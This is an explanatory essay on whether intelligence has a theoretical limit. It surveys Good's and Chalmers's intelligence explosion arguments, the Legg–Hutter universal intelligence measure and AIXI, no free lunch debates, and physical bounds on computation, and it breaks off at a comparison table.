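# Is There a Theoretical Limit on Intelligence?

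## What would count as a limit on intelligence?

A theoretical limit on intelligence, or ceiling, would be a level of cognitive ability that no system could exceed, regardless of its design or budget. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have proposed several, on grounds ranging from the speed of light to theorems of logic. Interest in these limits comes largely from the prediction of an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly and far beyond the human level. This might happen if AI systems can do some or all of the work of building more capable successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The expected result is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Skeptics doubt that machine intelligence can grow that far, and one reason they give is that intelligence has a ceiling. How much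 a ceiling matters depends on the headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling.

The arguments use a few ideas from computing and mathematics. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or a device can follow without using judgment, like the schoolbook method for long multiplication. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device for carrying out algorithms, now called a Turing machine. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and when it stops. Given enough time, a Turing machine can compute anything that a modern computer can.

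Many researchers make the stronger assumption that a Turing machine could in principle simulate every process in nature, including brains. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) calls this the strong Church–Turing thesis and adopts it as a working assumption. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a similar claim as a widely accepted conjecture and notes that the physicist Roger Penrose disputes it. If the conjecture is right, some program could do whatever a brain does, though it might require a great deal of computation.

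A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Something that doubles every two years is 32 times as large after ten years and about 1,000 times as large after twenty. Such growth cannot go on forever in a finite world. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an exponential curve usually turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which flattens when some factor limits the growth.

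### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the prediction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

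Good (1962) had sketched the idea three years before, proposing to start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He guessed that getting from the lizard to a human baby would multiply the cost many times, but that getting from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. One could then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess about cost assumes that the range from ordinary people to geniuses is narrow and that nothing special happens at the top of it.

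Good predicted the method better than the date. He thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to the quotations on organism.earth. In his 1965 abstract, he expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". A weak form of the feedback loop now exists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites AI companies' reports that AI is speeding up their research.

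The 1965 passage leaves open how many times a machine can design a more intelligent successor. Each step requires that a more intelligent machine is possible and that the current machine can find a design for it and build it.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers took the argument apart to show exactly what an opponent would have to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

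1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or unwillingness.

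Chalmers offers two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should produce it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on producing AI by an extendible method, meaning one that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot produce a genius by doing the same thing better. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Learning algorithms and artificial evolution seem extendible to Chalmers, and he expects that emulation would at least help people find an extendible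 method.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's chain, written as a mathematical induction. One step is the difference in intelligence between the first system that is more intelligent than its creator and that creator. If every system in the line can build a successor at least one step more intelligent than itself, enough repetitions lead to AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

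The argument presupposes some measure of intelligence, and Chalmers admits that it could fail under a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He also gives a version that doesn't use the word "intelligence". Suppose programming ability amplifies itself, because better programmers write better programmers, and correlates with other abilities that people care about. Then those abilities would explode too, whether or not we call them intelligence.

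Chalmers sorts the ways this could go wrong into three groups. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Correlation obstacles arise if few other abilities increase along with the self-amplifying one. Structural obstacles, the group that bears on ceilings, arise if no interesting ability amplifies itself. Chalmers names three structural obstacles and discusses local maxima separately, while Hutter counts all four together.

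- Limits in intelligence space: humans are already at or near the top.
- Failure to take off: higher levels exist, but humans are not intelligent enough to create anything above themselves.
- Diminishing returns: each generation improves on the last by less.
- Local maxima: every small change to a system makes it worse, although much better systems exist elsewhere.

Only limits in intelligence space limit intelligence itself. The other obstacles affect whether machines can reach higher levels, though they can stop progress just as completely. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over endless generations, these gains compound to a total of only about 21%. But shrinking gains do not always impose a limit. If each gain were 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on), intelligence would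 eventually pass any given level, though very slowly.

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit on intelligence. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but answers that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Turing, for example, designed a computer, which the average person does not do. As for local maxima, intelligence can vary along an enormous number of dimensions, which leaves many ways around them, and a designer can jump to a distant design that gradual improvement would never reach. These arguments suggest that intelligence can increase further but fall well short of proving it, and Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument against any of the obstacles. He guesses that lack of motivation or deliberate prevention is more likely to stop an intelligence explosion than any structural obstacle.

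### Four claims that get run together

"There is a limit to intelligence" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The most modest claim is that intelligence has some limit, and many proponents accept it. Chalmers expects physics to rule out infinite intelligence, and Hutter uses a formal measure on which one theoretical agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score.

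The claim that the ceiling lies near the human level is much stronger than the claim that a ceiling exists, and doesn't follow from it. Hutter grants an upper bound, then separately asks whether people might already be close to optimal at achieving their goals. He doubts it but says he cannot rule it out. Skeptics about superintelligence need the stronger claim, because a ceiling a million times higher than the best human would leave room for nearly everything that proponents predict.

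Another claim is that machines cannot match human intelligence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, makes humans superior to any machine. Hubert Dreyfus in 1972 and Roger Penrose in 1994 argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. These arguments would limit machines, but they do not show that intelligence itself has a limit. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a computer in the classical sense. If brains use some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could perhaps build devices that use it too.

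Last, people say that progress will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, hold that AI has its impact only as improvements turn into applications and spread through the economy, with "speed limits at each stage". A speed limit of this kind is a bottleneck, something that delays progress without fixing a level that nothing can pass. Genewein and colleagues list seven candidates on the way to superintelligence:

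- a shortage of good training data;
- demand for money, chips and energy that outruns supply;
- the possible inadequacy of neural networks;
- research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out;
- systems that can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones;
- the difficulty of evaluating a system more capable than its evaluators;
- a deliberate slowdown.

They leave open whether any of these would hold up progress for years or only slow it. Either way, the speed of progress doesn't determine how high intelligence can ultimately go.

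### Ability, efficiency and achievement

A limit could also apply to ability, to ability per unit of resource, or to achievement. A limit on ability would apply to every possible system, whatever its resources. A limit on ability per unit of resource would cap what a system can do with a given amount of energy, hardware or data, though a bigger system might still do more. A limit on achievement comes from the task. Tic-tac-toe has an optimal strategy, as Hutter observes, and nothing can play more intelligently than that, so even a superintelligence could only draw against a careful ten-year-old.

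Some researchers equate intelligence with efficiency. François Chollet, as Ord describes his view, takes intelligence to mean learning a wide variety of capabilities efficiently, so of two systems with the same skills, the one that needed less data and computation is more intelligent. Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency when modeling AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency is its research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. The distinction matters because more of one may not make up for a lack of the other. Standard growth models imply, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

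Genewein and colleagues think that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence even if no single system exceeded human level. Their threshold for superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. If they are right, a limit on an individual mind would not be a limit on what a population of minds can do, and a skeptic would have to argue for both limits.

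Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling at which an intelligence explosion might level off:

- Intelligence itself: even an optimal reasoner must run experiments to learn, can lose an unbalanced game, and may find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict.
- Intelligence per unit of resource: the best algorithms on the best hardware still have only the matter and energy within reach, and the solar system has one star out of the galaxy's 200 billion.
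- The hardware paradigm: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The algorithmic paradigm: the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- Training data: existing data may be too thin to teach certain skills, especially those that people cannot put into words.
- Earlier limits: flaws in the AI that starts the process may stall it before any of the other ceilings comes into play.

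These ceilings differ in how permanent they are. A new kind of chip would lift the hardware ceiling, and a successor to neural networks would lift the algorithmic one. Training data is listed here as a ceiling and in the DeepMind list as a bottleneck, and which description is right depends on the system. Data is a ceiling if the system can learn only from what people have already recorded, but a bottleneck if it can generate more through simulation or experiment. Ord's examples under "intelligence itself" are mostly limits on achievement. For example, an optimal reasoner can lose an unbalanced game without having reasoned badly. Ord concludes from the list that an intelligence explosion might stop far below the near-perfect rationality that discussions sometimes assume, and that two explosions with different starting points might stop at different levels.

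Genewein and colleagues also list the limits that no change of paradigm would remove, to support their remark that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

| Source of the limit | What it means for any intelligent system |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals cannot outrun light, and computation needs some minimum of energy, time and space. |
| Real time | Where simulation is too imprecise, as with weather, organisms or economies, an experiment takes as long as the world takes. |
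| Physical manipulation | Physics forbids some logically possible arrangements of matter, and building the others costs time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement restrict both prediction and control. |
| Complexity theory | Some problems appear to need impractical amounts of computation in their hardest cases, though approximate answers often come much more cheaply. |
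| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and any consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a program can generate leaves some truths unproved. |

All six limits apply to people as well as machines, so the table alone gives no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau there is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, because the advantages of digital minds grow with computing power. Such minds can run faster, hold more in working memory, copy themselves exactly and share what they learn. But they warn against drawing specific predictions from the table. It does not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

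## Does intelligence have a maximum on any formal measure?

The limits in the table above restrict what an intelligent system can do. Asking whether intelligence itself has a maximum requires a scale to measure it on. The most developed scale, by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, does have a maximum. The proof is short, but it is harder to work out what that maximum means for real machines.

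### A score for any agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so a tester can set any task by deciding what earns a reward.

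In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two 50-cent coins and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an intelligent player notices after a while and switches to guessing two.

The universal intelligence measure averages an agent's performance over all such environments and gives simpler ones more weight:

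Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π), or upsilon, is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
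- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

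Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

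The measure favors breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. The measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Since only ability counts, even an impossibly large table of stored answers could score well.

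### Why AIXI has the highest score

AIXI, which Hutter had defined a few years earlier, gets the top score. It treats every environment in E as a hypothesis about where it is, and first gives each a probability proportional to its weight in the formula. After each observation, it shifts probability towards the environments that made the observation likely. Before each action, it works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

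A toy case shows why expected reward has a maximum. Suppose there are only two environments and the agent gets two button presses. In the first environment, which has a probability of 2/3, each press of the left button gives a reward of 1/2 and the right button gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are swapped. An agent that presses left first learns which environment it is in and can then press the rewarded button, so its expected reward is 5/6. Pressing right first gives only 2/3. No agent can average more than 5/6, because no agent can know which environment it is in before the first press.

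AIXI does the same with infinitely many environments. Υ is the reward an agent can expect if someone picks its environment at random using the weights, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximize that quantity. AIXI's top score therefore follows almost directly from its definition.

Even the highest-scoring agent falls short of a perfect score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that every agent scores strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments always give the full reward and others never give any. The agent with the best average can also do worse than others in particular environments. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. By the 13th note an intelligent player says yes without hesitation, and the man pulls out a gun and shoots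 the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived.

### Approaching AIXI from below

No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can work out K(μ) in every case. To confirm that a program is the shortest, a computer would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those never finish running, and no general method can identify them. A search that finds a 40-bit program proves that K(μ) is at most 40, but a shorter program that is still running might later produce the same environment. Even if K(μ) were computable, working through every possible future would be infeasible.

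A computer can still approximate AIXI from below. It tries as many short programs as time allows, keeps those that fit the observations, and plans a limited number of steps ahead. With more time, it finds more programs and plans further. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms of this kind are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal gain in intelligence. This is partly because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try.

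Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, at least when later rewards count for less. A program could store AIXI's responses to every possible history for the first thousand or million steps and then do anything at all, because the remaining rewards would hardly matter. Someone would need to know AIXI's responses to write such a program. The result also means that there is no most intelligent computer program, since every program falls short of AIXI's score and some other program always gets closer.

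The measure is as hard to compute as AIXI, because it also contains K(μ). *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing K(μ) with a version that also counts a program's running time. Such a test could compare agents, but its results would depend on the sample and on the substitute for K(μ).

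### Bounded and unbounded scales

A maximum score seems to rule out an intelligence explosion, and Hutter uses games to examine whether it does. It would in a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, because programs can learn perfect play by playing against themselves. After that, faster computers would not improve their play.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, which a player could find by tracing every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. But this takes far more computation than anyone can perform. Hutter allows that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect player of the board game Go. So chess programs can, in practice, keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

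Suppose a perfect chess program has intelligence I = 1, and programs improve steadily until they reach it. On this scale there is no intelligence explosion. But one could equally measure intelligence as 1/(1−I). A program at 0.9 then scores 10, a program at 0.99 scores 100, and the score goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Both scales rank programs in the same order. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5, and a perfect program doesn't seem infinitely more intelligent than either. He admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous.

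Ord finds the same ambiguity in scales that AI researchers already use. Chess players' Elo ratings are based on a number for each player's strength, and a player with twice another's strength has 2-to-1 odds of winning. Elo is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a tenfold increase adds 400 points. A program that gains 100 points a year is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength. Researchers who describe progress in computer chess as merely linear have chosen to measure it in Elo.

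Switching between Elo and strength changes how fast progress looks, but it cannot turn bounded growth into unbounded growth, because the logarithm of a number grows without limit whenever the number does. Other changes of scale can make bounded growth unbounded. Ord compares the percentage of answers a system gets right with its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before making a mistake. When the percentage reaches 100, the time between failures becomes infinite. He likens this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole, which gave infinite values at its outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that these infinite values came from their choice of coordinates.

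Hutter's formula is a version of the same thing. If I is the share of steps that a system gets right, 1/(1−I) is the average number of steps up to and including its first mistake. This number matters in practice, for example in a 1,000-step job where mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the job.

| Steps done correctly | Average steps to a mistake | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
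|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | practically zero |
| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |

For someone who needs the whole job done, going from 99% to 99.9% turns a useless system into a useful one, even though the change looks trivial in the left-hand column. Hutter makes a similar point about the universal measure, suggesting that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score might decide who survives, much as split seconds decide races.

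The weights in the formula make this more than a remote possibility. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, going from losing every game to playing perfectly would raise an agent's score by at most 2^(−1000), a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point. Any single complex skill, however valuable, barely affects the score, so two agents could have nearly identical scores and very different effects on the world.

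An infinite score can be equally misleading. The research group METR has a popular measure called the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. Ord observes that it behaves somewhat like a time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems.

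Changing the scale doesn't affect which of two agents is better or whether a best one exists, but it can make the remaining distance to the best agent look tiny or infinite. A skeptic who cites the maximum of Υ as a reason to expect little progress would have to show that the remaining gains are small in some unit that people care about.

### The choice of universal machine

Even the ranking of agents on the universal measure depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine, a Turing machine that can run the programs of any other. This choice sets the language programs are written in, which affects their length. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because a program for one universal machine also runs on another with an interpreter in front of it. Program lengths therefore differ by at most the length of the interpreter.

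Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contrasts AIXI with pure prediction, where changing the universal Turing machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. AIXI has no such bound. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that a different action would have been better.

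Leike and Hutter base a proof on this weakness. They choose any computable way of behaving and construct a universal machine that gives great weight to an environment where everything proceeds normally unless the agent deviates from that behavior, after which it gets zero reward forever. An AIXI built on this machine conforms as long as conforming yields more than some small amount of reward. Experience cannot correct it, because an agent that never deviates cannot tell this environment from a normal one. In a game of predicting bits, such an AIXI could get stuck with a strategy that is right a third of the time, while random guesses would be right half the time.

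An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score almost the minimum on a measure built on another. An agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum if the measure is suitably rigged. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", although Hutter invented AIXI and helped to invent the measure.

How much this matters depends on whether there is a principled way to rule out rigged machines. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short interpreter doesn't obviously help, because the rigged machine needs just ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs if conforming only has to yield more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

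The measure has other problems besides the choice of machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Genewein and colleagues raise another objection, that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure if people want AI that is useful in this one. They reply that choosing a narrower set of worlds would require additional strong assumptions.

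Each choice of machine still yields a scale with a maximum, reached by that machine's own version of AIXI. Legg and Hutter's definition guarantees an upper bound because it caps the total reward at 1 and uses weights that add up to no more than 1. The more informative result is that an agent with given prior beliefs and observations cannot exceed a certain expected reward, however much computation it has.

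### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains its own hardware or another AIXI. It can model the world only from outside, as a player models a video game. Real machines are part of the world, so a maximum defined for agents outside it may be the wrong one for them.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents inside the world they predict. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. This could cause an infinite regress when agents predict each other. The paper avoids the regress with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. With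 these oracles, the hypotheses can include universes with other agents of the same kind, and the agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

This changes which behavior is best. Suppose two identical copies of an AI play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In standard game theory, betrayal is the best choice because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe reason that an identical copy will choose as they do, so they cooperate. The theory has equilibria instead of a single best agent. In an equilibrium, each agent does as well as it can given its beliefs about the others. An agent's success then depends partly on which other agents it interacts with, which makes it harder to say what a maximum of intelligence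 would be. The agents are still idealized, and the theory gives no estimate of how close a real machine could come.

### The no free lunch theorem

Some skeptics think the idea of a general scale is a mistake, and they often cite the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search algorithms in 1997. Under the theorem, no algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counting equally.

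An example with three coin flips shows why. Suppose you see the first two flips and have to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of heads (H) and tails (T). One rule is to predict that the third flip will match the second, and another is to predict that it will be the opposite.

| Flips you see | "Repeat" is right for | "Switch" is right for |
|---|---|---|
| HH | HHH | HHT |
| HT | HTT | HTH |
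| TH | THH | THT |
| TT | TTT | TTH |

If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is right half the time, because each pair of flips is followed equally often by heads and by tails. A little regularity in the world is enough to make one rule better than another. For example, if HHH and TTT are each three times as likely as any other sequence, "repeat" is right two-thirds of the time and "switch" only one-third.

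François Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems. Humans are specialized in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. If he is right, there is no general scale of intelligence for a machine to climb.

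The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a reply for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which MIRI (2017) published. He pointed out that the theorem concerns a universe without patterns, in which a thousand heads in a row would tell you nothing about the next flip. We live in a universe with patterns, and in such a universe some methods are more general than others. Yudkowsky compared four ways to predict coin flips:

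- Always give heads a 73% chance. This is ideal for one particular coin.
- Use Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as (M+1)/(M+N+2). It learns the bias of any coin. After four heads and no tails, for instance, it gives tails a chance of 1/6.
- Ask a human, who can also spot patterns such as HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only learn that heads come up a third of the time.
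- Use Solomonoff induction, the incomputable method of prediction built into AIXI, which can learn any pattern that a short program generates.

Each method handles a wider range of worlds than the one before, and the flexible methods lose little even if the flips are random. On the octopus, Yudkowsky observed that humans have walked on the Moon, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for it. His essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that using it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

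Legg and Hutter had already rejected the same objection to their measure because they do not weight environments equally. They allowed that a more general theorem might limit computable agents, but knew of none. Applying the original theorem to the real world would also lead to the false conclusion that humans are no better than lizards at solving problems.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more careful case in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He concedes that the theorem depends on counting all problems equally and relies instead on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a system to some problems handicaps it on others. He compares superintelligence to a superorganism fitter than every living species in that species' own environment, which would have to multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks both can be defined but not built.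 He adds that specialists will outcompete any generalist, and cites a study in which no game-playing program did well across the full selection of games.

Trade-offs like these are real, but they only bind a system that has already made the best use of its resources. One of Hoel's readers commented that humans may be far from the point where a gain in one ability requires a loss in another. The reader also noted that software can reshape itself for the task at hand. An orca cannot become a bacterium, but an AI system that needs to play perfect chess openings can run a chess program.

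Recent developments also count against the picture of one AI per task. Hoel first published the essay in 2017, when one program might fly a plane and another filter spam. He has since added that single systems now do well on many tasks and that he expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks superintelligence is impossible. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI achievements in 2026 includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. General-purpose models did much of this work.

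The dispute resumed in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. LeCun argued that general intelligence does not exist and that humans think their own intelligence is general only because they cannot imagine the problems they cannot solve. Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but said that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary. He said that a person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but would be hopelessly inefficient at most of it.

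If LeCun is right that people are bad at most problems, there is a great deal of room for something better, so his claim is a poor reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. A machine could also outdo people at all the problems they care about without being good at every possible problem.

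## How much intelligence do the laws of physics allow?

The universal intelligence measure doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses, but a real machine consists of matter and runs on energy. Physics limits how many operations a given amount of matter and energy can perform, how much information it can hold and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. Deriving a ceiling on intelligence from these limits also requires knowing how much intelligence a given number of operations can produce, which can't be determined from physics alone.

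### Five bounds on computation

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit:

heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The basic laws of motion never merge two states, so the information about which state the bit was in must pass into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. In 2016 experimenters flipped a tiny magnetic bit using 44% more energy than the minimum.

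Four other bounds limit speed, storage and communication:

- The Margolus–Levitin bound: operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ, where E is the computer's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A quantum system needs time to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one, and more energy allows a faster change. Each joule allows up to 6 × 10^33 operations per second. Theorists have since described quantum algorithms that would get around this bound, so it may be less absolute than the others.
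- Bremermann's limit: bits processed per second ≤ mc²/h, where m is the computer's mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. This older estimate comes to about 1.4 × 10^50 for one kilogram, a quarter of what the Margolus–Levitin bound allows.
- The Bekenstein bound: bits stored ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2), for a sphere of radius R that contains energy E. For one kilogram in a one-liter sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole would reach it.
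- The speed of light: delay ≥ distance/c. A signal needs at least a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimeters, and about 43 milliseconds to travel the length of the Earth's diameter.

The speed of light limits how fast signals can travel, but it still allows very large machines. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 100 meters per second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain. Light travels 300 kilometers in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could be as tightly coordinated as a brain.

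### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how powerful a one-kilogram, one-liter computer could be. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules. If all of that energy went into computing, the Margolus–Levitin bound would allow 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. To estimate the computer's memory, Lloyd counted the states available to radiation with that much energy in a liter of space and got about 2 × 10^31 bits, far below the Bekenstein bound.

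This computer's matter would have turned into radiation at over half a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat, which its surface can radiate only at a limited rate. Even if just one operation in ten billion went wrong, the power flowing through it would be 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. A signal would take about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip, so the machine would have to work on a huge number of things in parallel. Compressing it into a black hole would remove this delay, but the black hole would evaporate in about 10^(−19) seconds, and physicists don't know whether a black hole can compute at all.

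Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit, and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, each bit could take part in about 10^15 operations per second, for a total of about 10^40 operations per second. This is still an upper limit and doesn't include a design for such a computer. Getting data in and out would also be a serious problem.

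Lloyd later did the same calculation for the whole universe in *Computational capacity of the universe*. He found that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since it began.

### A brain, a chip and a data center on one scale

Landauer's limit is a better benchmark for existing machines because they all erase bits constantly. To compare machines, suppose that each operation multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them. That erases 16 bits, which takes at least 4.6 × 10^(−20) joules, so one joule allows at most about 2 × 10^19 operations.

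*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) assumes that GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, perform 2.5 × 10^11 operations per joule when training a model. At that rate, a 1,000-watt chip performs 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second. A data center that draws a gigawatt, about as large as any in 2026, performs 2.5 × 10^20.

The brain's computing speed is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what counts as one of its operations. It has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal every second or two on average. Counting each signal as one operation gives about 10^14 per second. The figure is lower if a well-written program could skip much of this detail, and higher if the chemistry inside each neuron also does important computing. Most estimates fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second.

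| System | Power | Operations per second | Landauer limit at that power | Orders of magnitude below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
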